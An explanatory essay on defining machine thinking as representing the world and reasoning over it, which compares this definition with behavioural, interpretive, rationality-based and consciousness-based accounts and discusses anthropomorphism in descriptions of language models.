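# Defining Thinking in AI Systems as Representing the World and Reasoning over It

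## What does it mean to define thinking as representing the world and reasoning over it?

One widespread definition of thinking is forming internal representations of the world and reasoning over them. The psychologists Holyoak and Morrison (2012) come closest to a textbook wording in *Thinking and Reasoning*, where they define thinking as the "systematic transformation of mental representations of knowledge" to describe how the world is or might be, often in pursuit of a goal. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the idea with little change. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) defines thinking as the manipulation of internal representations to solve problems, reason about the world and generate new ideas. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) offers knowledge representation, reasoning and learning as a minimalist definition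 of rational AI. None of these definitions mentions humans, feelings or an inner voice, which is much of their appeal to anyone who wants to avoid anthropomorphism, the mistake of ascribing human characteristics to things that lack them, when asking whether a machine thinks.

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, guides what the system does, and can be wrong about it. Reasoning is moving from some representations to others based on how their contents bear on one another. Philosophers disagree about the details of both.

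### A route from a list and a route from a map

Suppose two delivery robots serve the same house. One follows a fixed list: drive 200 metres, turn right, drive 300 metres, stop. The other stores a map of the district's junctions and the lengths of the streets between them. On the map, the depot is 200 metres from junction A and 250 from junction B, the house is 300 metres from A and 350 from B, and a 100-metre lane joins A to B. To plan a trip, the second robot adds up the street lengths along each possible path and chooses the shortest, which is 500 metres through A. On an ordinary morning both robots drive the same route, so an observer couldn't tell which one uses a map.

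Then a road crew closes the street between A and the house. The list robot reaches A, turns right and runs into the barrier. The map robot removes the closed street from its map and searches for a new route from its current position. The house is 450 metres away through the lane and B, and 800 metres away back through the depot, so the robot takes the lane. Nobody gave it that route. It combined stored facts about several streets, and the combination worked because of what those facts were about. The map can also be wrong. If it still includes a footbridge that the city has pulled down, the robot will plan a trip across it, and the false entry explains why the robot gets stuck at the water's edge.

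The list may represent something too, since a robot following it also goes wrong when the streets change. But the list robot certainly lacks the reasoning that the definition requires, because it has no procedure for deriving a third entry from two others. Similarly, a robot with a full map in memory but no means of searching it would have the makings of representations but do no reasoning.

In 1948 the American psychologist Edward Tolman hypothesised that rats find their way using cognitive maps, inner representations of how a place is laid out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, psychologists at the time preferred to speak only of stimulus and response and scorned the idea, which stayed on the fringe well into the 1970s, until behavioural and neurophysiological evidence for it built up.

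Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and the content is what that state represents. In the robot's case, the vehicle is a pattern of bits in memory, and the content is that a 100-metre lane joins A to B. A printed street plan has the same content in ink, and a rat's brain might have something like it in the firing of cells. The definition does not specify a vehicle or a format. Sentences can express "not" and "or", but negating a map does not produce another map, so many cognitive scientists posit that several formats coexist.

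### From Craik's models to cognitive science

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "reckoning", meaning arithmetic. The modern form of the idea owes more to the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, whose book *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) split the prediction of an event into three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and then translates the result back, either by building a bridge to the design or by noticing that the prediction has come true. Reasoning with symbols that stand for the bridge teaches the person roughly what a full-scale trial would have taught.

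Craik held that machines already did this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys and levers, combines oscillations of different frequencies into one that closely follows the rise and fall of the tide at a given place. It looks nothing like the sea, but it shares what Craik called a relation-structure with the tide, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. He argued that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of outside reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. He considered symbolism the essential feature of thought, and explicitly not "the mind" or "the self", though he thought his hypothesis would attribute consciousness to matter organised in certain ways. He also expected any model to break down somewhere, because it only works like the thing it models and so must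 differ from it at some point.

In the same year, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts suggested that something like a Turing machine might be a good model of the mind. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols one at a time by following a finite table of instructions. Their suggestion grew into the computational theory of mind, which holds that reasoning, deciding and solving problems are computations. Michael Rescorla stresses in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the theory's defenders mean this literally. They hold that the mind is a computing system, and that neurons, silicon chips or even pulleys could in principle carry out the same computation.

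Hilary Putnam brought the theory into philosophy in 1967 by identifying mental states with the states of such a machine. But such a machine has finitely many states, while a person can think indefinitely many thoughts. Putnam's version also did not explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor focused on the symbols a machine manipulates rather than on its states. If thinkers have inner words for John, Mary and loving, and ways of combining them, they can think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. Thinking is then a causal sequence of such representations. For example, believing that whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale causes the belief that Moby Dick is a mammal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor originally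 argued that the only plausible psychological models of the day presupposed representations with the structure of language. His theory includes both representation and reasoning, but it also claims that the representations resemble sentences, which many reject.

Daniel Dennett raised a well-known difficulty after hearing a programmer say of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early", although the program contained nothing equivalent to that sentence. Fodor answered by distinguishing representations from the rules for manipulating them. A chess program has to represent the board, but it need not represent every rule that governs its play, just as the map robot can prefer short routes without storing the sentence "short routes are best".

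The philosopher Paul Thagard describes the central hypothesis of cognitive science in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Cognitive Science* (1996, last revised 2023). It holds that thinking is best understood in terms of representational structures in the mind and computational procedures that operate on them. Schools disagree about what these structures and procedures are. Logicians propose sentences and deduction, students of mental imagery propose pictures and operations such as scanning and rotating, and those who model the mind with artificial neural networks propose linked units and the spread of activation among them. Only this breadth lets the definition apply to present AI systems, but it also means that the hypothesis rules out rather little, since so many rival theories satisfy it.

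### Usage, theory or stipulation

Someone who defines thinking may be describing how people use the word, stating a theory of what thinking is, or choosing what the word will mean in a piece of research. People who argue about AI often do not say which they are doing.

As a report of how people use the word "think", the definition is partial at best. Holyoak and Morrison begin with usage, and note that the word covers belief ("I think that water is necessary for life"), solving problems, foresight, and being lost in thought with no particular aim. In 1989 the psychologists Rips and Conrad had college students judge how mental terms relate to one another. The students judged planning to be a kind of deciding, deciding a kind of reasoning, reasoning a kind of conceptualising, and conceptualising a kind of thinking, which was the most general term. A psychology textbook chapter, Macmillan's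 *Thinking, Language, and Intelligence*, gives both a broad sense, which includes all conscious mental activity, and a narrow one, the manipulation of mental representations.

Taken as a theory, the definition is more like "water is H₂O". Chemists discovered that by studying water, not by asking what people mean by the word, which people can use without having heard of hydrogen. Craik, Fodor and Thagard were all offering theories in this sense. Fodor restricted his account to beliefs that play a causal role in an actual train of thought, and did not try to match ordinary talk. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, for example, but few have ever considered the matter, and it is implausible that a sentence to that effect was already in their heads. The way to challenge such a theory is with evidence, such as a clear case of thinking without any representations.

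A stipulated definition is neither true nor false, and researchers judge it by its usefulness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search for the purpose of evaluating language models. A system starts from an input *x* and moves through intermediate states *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, choosing each move based on the previous state. It halts at the first state *s*ₖ that satisfies a stopping condition, *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1, so the number of steps must vary with the problem. The paper contrasts reasoning with memorisation and with "comprehension", which it defines as the use of learned associations. If a multiple-choice question asks where Sammy might go to find people, and the right option is "populated areas", a system can answer by association alone, so the question does not test reasoning in this sense. "Comprehension" has a different meaning in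 ordinary English, but that hardly matters if the stipulation helps researchers find out why a model got an answer right or wrong. Turing similarly replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

An objection to the definition in one of these roles may not apply to it in the others. Most people would perhaps balk at saying that the map robot thinks, but that is a fact about usage and doesn't count against the theory. Evidence that human thought sometimes works without representations would weaken the theory, but a laboratory could still use the stipulation. The roles are not fully independent, though. A theory that covered hardly anything people call thinking would be a theory of something else, and people care about a stipulated definition because of what the word already means. Few would care whether a program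 "reasons" if the term meant only that it stops after a variable number of steps. The philosophers Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) are careful to separate the roles in *How LLMs Might Think*. They use a behavioural test to tell inference from association in language models, but deny that such a test can replace an account of what thinking is. Holyoak and Morrison mix the roles more freely. They start from everyday speech, add what they call "quite a few stipulations", and describe the result as preliminary.

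Thinking in this sense is also separate from consciousness, understanding and intelligence. Consciousness is awareness, and Holyoak and Morrison, like Gottlieb and colleagues, allow that thinking can occur without it. Understanding is a grasp of what words or thoughts mean, and it may require more than thinking does. The philosopher Cheryl Chen holds in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that it requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Intelligence is how well a system copes with a range of problems, so a system can think and still be stupid. Holyoak and Morrison expect a full history of human thinking to include "quite a few chapters on stupidity".

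### Language models and the dispute over them

When people ask whether AI thinks, they usually have language models in mind, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple numerical units arranged in layers, that developers train to predict text. The network turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector and passes the vectors through its layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, in proportion to their relevance. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets a model identify "class" as what "it" refers to. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "To be or not to",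 the most likely is "be". The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Such a network contains two kinds of numbers. Weights are the lasting strengths of the connections between units, and activations are temporary values that the network computes while processing a particular input. Training sets the weights. During pretraining, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with real text, often trillions of words of it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. They also teach the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

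Under this definition, activations are the natural candidates for the vehicles of representation, but it is hard to say what content they have, if any. Reasoning might happen as one layer's activations give rise to the next, in the written trace, or in both together. The training objective does not settle these questions. Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict the next token can do nothing except predict tokens. The same inference would imply that animals only reproduce, because natural selection shaped them for reproduction.

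Disputes over whether a language model thinks often depend on unstated definitions. Millière and Buckner describe a field in which researchers looking at the same system disagree over whether it shows genuine intelligence or pattern-matching. The researchers have no agreed way to settle the question, partly because different disciplines use words like "reasoning" and "understanding" differently. For example, the paper by Gottlieb and colleagues responds to Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who had argued that language models do not think, on the grounds that if they did they would be rational, and that they would not be. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a thinker may be neither rational nor irrational. They suspect that the models, if they think at all, think purely by association, with one state leading to the next without inference. Holyoak and Morrison, however, require more of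 thinking than "unconstrained associations". If Gottlieb and colleagues are right about how the models work, a model could count as thinking by their standard and quite possibly fail Holyoak and Morrison's, even if both sides agreed about everything happening inside it.

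## What other definitions of machine thinking compete with this one?

The main alternatives define thinking by how a system behaves, whether treating it as a thinker makes sense of what it does, whether it responds correctly to evidence, or whether it has experiences and meanings of its own. The choice of definition affects both which machines count as thinking and what an investigator should examine to find out.

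### Behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing thought that defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use would reduce the question of whether machines can think to an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He proposed a party game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a billion bits of storage (125 megabytes) would leave an average interrogator with no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

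The best argument for Turing's test is that people judge one another in the same way. Examiners use oral examinations to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it parrot-fashion. Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written. The examiner asks why the sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind that comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing thought that if a program could keep this up, even a sceptic would hesitate to call it an easy trick.

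Turing also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but fail the test because it is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine passes. Passing the test is therefore sufficient for thinking but not necessary. The test also rewards a machine for hiding its strengths. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the answer comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100.

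Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that human judges are unreliable at telling whether a machine thinks. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning stock replies, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Other judges might reject a machine that does think because its style seems mechanical. Block therefore considered a definition without a judge, in which intelligence, meaning the possession of thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He granted for the sake of argument that "sensible" could be defined exactly, then described a machine that satisfies the definition but does not think.

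Block imagined a machine that stores every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible. There are only finitely many, so he supposed that a large and clever team could write them all down. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. It replies sensibly for the whole hour, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every joke and argument in advance.

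Block argued that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows facts about how behavior is produced to overturn a verdict based on performance, so he was not giving the word a new meaning by considering what goes on inside. In his example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second on one board and first on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves across. Jones's moves are brilliant, but anyone who learns his method stops thinking that he is a brilliant player. Block would still count Martians who trade with us and write for our journals as intelligent, even if psychologists found that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours. He claimed only that at least one kind of process, looking up prepared answers, is not enough for intelligence.

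Nobody could build this machine. If an interrogator had just 1,000 things to say at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns could take 10⁹⁰ different courses, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The machine is still a counterexample to the definition, which has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. But a real machine that passes a long test must be doing something that takes less storage than lookup. Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's conclusion in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

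Language models have turned this into a practical dispute. Millière and Buckner report that the models reliably pass short controlled Turing tests. They say the models are not literally Block's machine because, although they memorise some of their training text word for word, they can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that their training data did not contain. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, sets out three claims that cannot all be true: anything that passes the test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models are "stochastic parrots" that do not think. Anyone who defines thinking by the test and accepts the second claim has to reject the third, while someone persuaded by Block can reject the first. Rapaport thinks that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take the models to be intelligent,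 since the social and moral problems come from taking their output at face value.

On a behavioural definition, the only relevant evidence is what a system does or would do. Block's machine therefore counts as thinking on this definition but not on the representational one, because it resembles the delivery robot with a fixed list on a much larger scale and reasons no more than that robot does. The robot with a map, by contrast, reasons but cannot hold a conversation, so Turing's test does not settle whether it thinks.

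### Interpretation

Daniel Dennett also began with behaviour, but he asked which description best predicts it. *Agents and Philosophy*, an online guide, summarises the three strategies that he distinguished in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). An observer can predict what a system will do from the laws of physics, from its design, or by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it will act rationally on them, which Dennett called the intentional stance. Calculating voltages or tracing code by hand is an impractical way to predict a chess program's next move. It is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and can see the threat to its queen. For Dennett, to have a belief is to be a system whose behaviour an observer can best predict by attributing that belief, and nothing inside the system needs to correspond to it sentence by sentence. He therefore saw nothing wrong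 with the remark that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early".

The computer scientist John McCarthy took a similar view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He ascribed beliefs even to a thermostat, which on his account can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or about right. People can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but McCarthy used the example because such a simple case shows clearly what ascribing a belief means. He expected ascribing beliefs to be most useful for systems that people only partly understand, including complicated programs and other people.

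This approach is attractive because it holds machines and humans to the same standard. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a short comic dialogue, an audience member objects to a speaker who attributes beliefs to language models to explain their decisions. The speaker replies that people's beliefs are unclear too, because the beliefs researchers find depend on how they elicit them, and what people report often fails to explain what they do.

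Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, attribute beliefs to ChatGPT on different grounds. They start from plain observations, such as that someone asked ChatGPT for the capital of France and it understood and answered the question. People make such observations reliably about one another, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to distrust them about ChatGPT. Answering a question makes sense as an action only if whoever answers has understood the question, believes something about the matter and intends to reply. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, whatever justifies the observation also justifies ascribing the beliefs and intentions it requires. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

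They first answer two common objections. One is that ChatGPT is "just" autocomplete, which is close to the redescription fallacy. They reply that a van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but not just that. The other is that ChatGPT's strange mistakes prove it has no mind. But young children also give irrelevant answers and invent things, and adults remember events that never happened. Aliens with perfect recall would be wrong to conclude that humans have no minds because humans cannot say what they did 742 days ago.

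There are other ways to understand the remark that ChatGPT answered a question. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory notes that on widely accepted theories of meaning, a chatbot's output should be meaningless because it is produced without any intention to communicate. He proposes that people who talk with chatbots engage in a kind of make-believe, and that the output has meaning only within that fiction. Cappelen and Dever reject this view and also deny that remarks like the one about ChatGPT are merely loose or metaphorical.

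Block's lookup machine is a harder case for both kinds of interpretation. Dennett could dismiss the claim that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, because the claim predicts nothing that people could not predict without it. That answer does not work for Block's machine, because the easiest way to predict its replies would be to attribute Aunt Bertha's opinions and memories to it, and the predictions would succeed for the whole hour. Someone chatting with it would also observe, in Cappelen and Dever's sense, that it answered the question. A defender could say that observation is fallible, and that anyone who learns about the table should withdraw the report. But then facts about the mechanism can overturn an ascription, and the dispute becomes one about which mechanisms do so. This is awkward for Cappelen and Dever, who argue that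 studying a model's inner workings cannot help anyone discover its mental states.

The relevant evidence here is a coherent pattern of behaviour across many situations. Millière and Buckner note that language models' answers shift with the wording of a prompt, which by this standard counts against their having stable beliefs. Interpretation and the representational definition often give the same answer. The robot with the list seems to want to reach the house, but predictions based on that desire fail once the road crew closes the street, while the robot with the map still behaves as predicted. The two definitions give different answers for the lookup machine. They also differ on McCarthy's thermostat if having beliefs is enough for thinking, because the thermostat, even if it represents the temperature, derives nothing further from it.

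### Rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue from the idea that thinkers are by their nature rational. Gottlieb and colleagues set out the argument like this:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. Therefore, language models do not think.

The argument is valid, since a supposition that leads to both a claim and its denial must be false. Here, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its starting beliefs entail or support its conclusion. This standard is fairly modest, and Stoljar and Zhang accept the evidence that people make systematic mistakes.

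To support the first premise, they argue that if a supposed thinker's beliefs never supported one another, it would be better to conclude that it is not a thinker than that it is so irrational. The second premise depends on what a language model's beliefs would be about. Stoljar and Zhang hold that a model's evidence concerns statistical patterns among words. If a model learns that "Paris" usually follows "The capital of France is" and concludes that Paris is the capital of France, they regard this as a mistake, because it moves from a fact about words to a fact about a city. If the model concludes only that "Paris" is the likely next word, the inference is correct, but the model is reasoning only about words.

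The second premise looks doubtful. A historian who knows a vanished city only from documents also starts from words. People mostly write true things about capitals, so many people writing the same sentence is decent evidence that it is true. But whether a model uses it as evidence depends on what happens inside the model.

Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise instead. They argue that being irrational, in the relevant sense, means making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences. Since inferring is a form of thinking, anything irrational thinks. If language models did draw unjustified conclusions about the world from words, that would show that they think badly.

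But they don't believe that the models are irrational, because they suspect that any thinking the models do is purely associative. A thought of Paris may bring up a thought of France without any rule or reason connecting them, which leaves nothing to assess as rational or irrational. People think this way too. Someone who hears the word "unscrupulous", for example, might say "that made me think of lawyers". In their view, a mind that thought only by association would still be a mind.

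Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish association from inference by what can break the transition. Someone who eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and then vomits will feel sick at the smell of it afterwards. Learning that the fish had poison on it, and that lutefisk itself is harmless, does not remove the feeling. It can be removed by extinction, in which the smell occurs repeatedly without the sickness, or by counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value, such as a reward, to the smell. An inference, however, can be undone by a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that a transition is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning, not reasons, can directly change it.

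They then describe ways to change what a language model does. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always continue "sleep" with "furiously". After further training on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it would stop doing so, which looks like extinction. If a model tells users that their questions are stupid, developers can give those replies low scores until they disappear, which looks like counterconditioning. Developers can also raise the "temperature", a setting that makes the choice of the next word more random, but this affects every transition between words at once and reveals no more about a particular one than an electrode in the brain would.

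Conversation is the difficult case because models appear to respond to reasons in it. If a user tells a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, it will stop treating Baltimore as the capital of Texas. If a user gives it the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, then asks what goes with 4, it will answer 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this does not look much like associative learning, but they deny that it is rational influence. They argue that a reason can influence a thinker only if the thinker believes it, and that a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation.

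The argument depends mostly on this step, which is also its weakest. A person with severe amnesia can follow a proof line by line and respond to an objection. It would be odd to deny that they were reasoning because they formed no lasting memory of it. If a model's activations can represent what a user has just written, they could serve the same purpose as that person's short-term memory. Gottlieb and colleagues also consider whether the attention mechanism might respond to reasons, and reply that nobody could tell without already knowing whether the model makes inferences. That is fair, but it leaves the question open, so it doesn't support the view that the model only associates.

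Computer scientists have their own tradition of equating intelligence with rationality, by which they mean rational action. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian treat an agent as a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action, and they put what it does before "whether it thinks at all". They consider perfect rationality too strict a standard because computing the best action takes time. A chess program that always finds the right move, for example, may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose judging a program by whether it does as well as its hardware and task allow. This standard is useful to engineers, but it leaves open whether a system that meets it is thinking.

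Stoljar and Zhang look at whether a system's other beliefs support its conclusions, so an investigator first has to know what those beliefs are about. Their standard and the representational definition can disagree about a bad reasoner. Suppose a robot has a good map but follows a faulty rule, concluding that any street with a barrier is closed because closed streets have barriers. If most of its inferences are like this one, it is not rational and so, for Stoljar and Zhang, probably not a thinker. The representational definition would still count it, because it represents the streets and derives conclusions about them. A robot with a badly outdated map and sound rules counts as a thinker under both, because false beliefs can still support one another. Gottlieb and colleagues are more permissive and would also count a mind that only associates.

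### Consciousness and intrinsic meaning

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program could never be enough to produce understanding. In his thought experiment, the Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules specify and passes them back, and the people outside believe a native speaker wrote the answers. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet understands none of the conversation.

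Searle's argument concerns intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a thought is about something. *Term Paper Topics*, a page for philosophy students, lays out the steps. Marks on paper have derived intentionality, because they are about something only because readers take them to be. Thoughts need no reader, so they have original intentionality, and so does all cognition. The Chinese Room supports the further premise that following rules for manipulating strings of symbols produces at most derived intentionality. Computation in Turing's sense is exactly this kind of rule-following, so computation alone is not cognition. Block's argument is much narrower. He expected that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, but Searle's argument would deny cognition to that machine too if its abilities came entirely from its program.

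The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand a word. Critics respond that the man's ignorance does not settle whether the system inside him understands Chinese. Rapaport makes a related point about the description of language models as merely stitching words together. At the same level of description, a human brain merely fires neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that this somehow produces meaning.

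Searle can accept that thinking is representing the world and reasoning over it, and still deny that a computer's states represent anything, except to the people who use it. The dispute is then about what makes an internal state represent something.

Others hold that reasoning requires experience. In *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning*, the philosopher Rebecca Lowe argues that AI systems only do "zombie reasoning". The term comes from the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that looks and acts like a person but has no inner life. Suppose, she writes, that a scientist took away your self-awareness for five minutes and manipulated your brain into producing a neat set of conclusions. Lowe thinks you would not count that as your own reasoning, and that a driver whose hands turn the steering wheel while their mind is elsewhere isn't reasoning about the turn either. She also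 worries that careless use of the word "reasoning" obscures a moral difference, because people who reason about whether to kill someone and then do it can be blamed in a way that a thing without reasoning never could be.

A reader's comment below her essay makes two good objections. First, the scientist and the steering wheel do not isolate self-awareness, because those cases may also involve no reasoning from one conclusion to another. Second, if zombies are conceivable, then for all anyone knows everybody else is one, yet people correctly describe each other as reasoning every day, based on what they can observe. Turing had answered an earlier version of the view in the same way. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this means the only way to be sure that a machine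 thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. He said people avoid this problem by the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

Searle believed that thought depends on the causal powers of brains or of something equivalent, so on his view neither conversation nor a complete account of a program could establish that a machine thinks. Lowe would require evidence that the machine is conscious, and researchers have no agreed test for that. Neither would say that the robot with the map thinks, however well it plans, or that a language model thinks if it fails to meet their respective requirements. Lowe's requirement would also rule out unconscious thinking in people, yet someone who gives up on a crossword clue and later finds the answer in the shower seems to have worked on it without being aware of doing so. Millière and Buckner report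 that many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject demanding accounts of reasoning because they leave out what people may do unconsciously and what animals may do. Lowe's commenter suggests using "conscious reasoning" to mark the difference.

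## Why are representation and reasoning considered less anthropomorphic than other mental terms?

Representation and reasoning seem less anthropomorphic than most mental terms because researchers can define them by what internal states do, without mentioning feelings, a self or human biology. Saying that a robot represents a street assumes much less about the robot than saying that it fears the traffic.

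### Two opposite errors

The word "anthropomorphism" comes from the Greek for "human form". The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997), traces criticism of anthropomorphism back to the philosopher Xenophanes, who objected that Homer's gods behaved like people and joked that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses. Some researchers use the word neutrally. Watt (1998), in *Seeing things as people*, uses it for the natural human tendency to ascribe human characteristics, especially mental ones, to nonhuman things, a tendency that can produce both true and false beliefs. In arguments about AI, though, the word usually refers to a mistake. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define anthropomorphic bias as attributing human qualities to language models without justification.

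Using a human word for something nonhuman is a mistake only when it ascribes more than the evidence justifies, as when someone concludes that a chatbot feels sorry because it has typed an apology. The word may be a joke, as when someone says that the printer is sulking, or it may be accurate, as when someone says that a jay remembers where it hid its food. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept mental terms as shorthand for what AI systems do, provided that writers make clear how much they mean by the terms and separate comparisons of functions from claims about underlying capacities.

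The opposite mistake is anthropocentrism, which means denying that a system has a capacity because it does not have it in the human way. Millière and Rathkopf describe one form of it, "mechanistic chauvinism". A mechanistic chauvinist would deny that a neural network can really add because the general method it learned differs from the one people use, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Millière and Rathkopf reply that what matters is whether the method is general. A table of memorised sums would not count, because it could not handle a new sum. They liken mechanistic chauvinism to "anthropofabulation", Cameron Buckner's word for defining psychological terms around humans while exaggerating how well humans perform.

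*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) contrasts two mistakes people make about these models. Some treat fluent, wide-ranging performance as evidence of human-like understanding, while others treat next-token prediction and the lack of a body as proof that the models have no access to meaning. Refusing to describe machines in mental terms at all would be enough to avoid anthropomorphism, but "represents" and "reasons" are attractive because they seem to avoid both mistakes.

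### The case for the two terms

The definition specifies what representations do without referring to neurons, just as a bottle opener is anything that takes the caps off bottles, whatever its material. Millière and Rathkopf argue that if the definition of a capacity included facts about how human bodies implement it, no silicon computer could have the capacity, as a matter of logic, and experiments on computers would be pointless. Leaving those facts out makes it an empirical question whether a computer has the capacity. Searle would say that the definition omits what matters most, the causal powers of the brain.

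Millière and Rathkopf apply the same approach to "competence". Psychologists often define it as the internal knowledge behind an ability, but one can object that only people have knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf define it as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition still fits a student who has mastered a subject but fails the exam out of nervousness, and it applies to a machine without requiring the machine to know anything. One of the main objections to the approach is that a definition by role can still favour humans if the role is too closely modelled on people.

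Another argument is that scientists already use these terms for subjects very unlike humans. Tolman attributed maps to rats, and Fodor held that a chess program has to represent the board. In *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019), the psychologist Richard Byrne points to long-running research on whether birds navigate with the mental equivalent of a compass, driven by the sun or stars, or of a map, driven by the earth's magnetism. An essay on animal minds in the magazine Asterisk reports that honeybees can learn rules that involve abstract representations of sameness and difference. Birds have no neocortex, and a bee's brain is roughly the size of a grass seed. Established use shows that the terms can help explain behaviour even when the explainer has little reason to expect a human-like mind, though it doesn't prove that scientists are right about any of these animals.

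Describing a system as representing and reasoning also doesn't imply that it has feelings, a self or motives. According to Freire and colleagues, psychologists who study how people attribute minds often separate agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain, pleasure and hunger. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more emotion were slightly less likely to.

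Saying that a system represents something also does not imply that it has a particular motive. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers compares a system that believes members of some group are often denied loans with a system that has this outcome as a goal. Both represent the same state of affairs, but only the second is working to bring it about.

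"Hallucination", the usual word for a language model's false statements, is a more loaded term than "misrepresentation". Mills and Angell, as summarised by Freire and colleagues, object that a hallucination is a perceptual experience of something that isn't there, and that a model can produce a false sentence without having any such experience. "Misrepresentation" would imply only that an internal state is wrong about something. Even that needs evidence, since a system with no representation of the matter could also produce a false sentence.

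The remaining argument is that experiments can refute claims about representation. Early in the twentieth century, a horse named Clever Hans appeared to do sums, tapping out the answers with his hoof. If Hans had represented the numbers and added them, he should have done as well when he could not see anyone who knew the answer. An investigation showed that he was reading his questioners' faces and bodies. The claim that Hans enjoyed arithmetic would have been much harder to refute.

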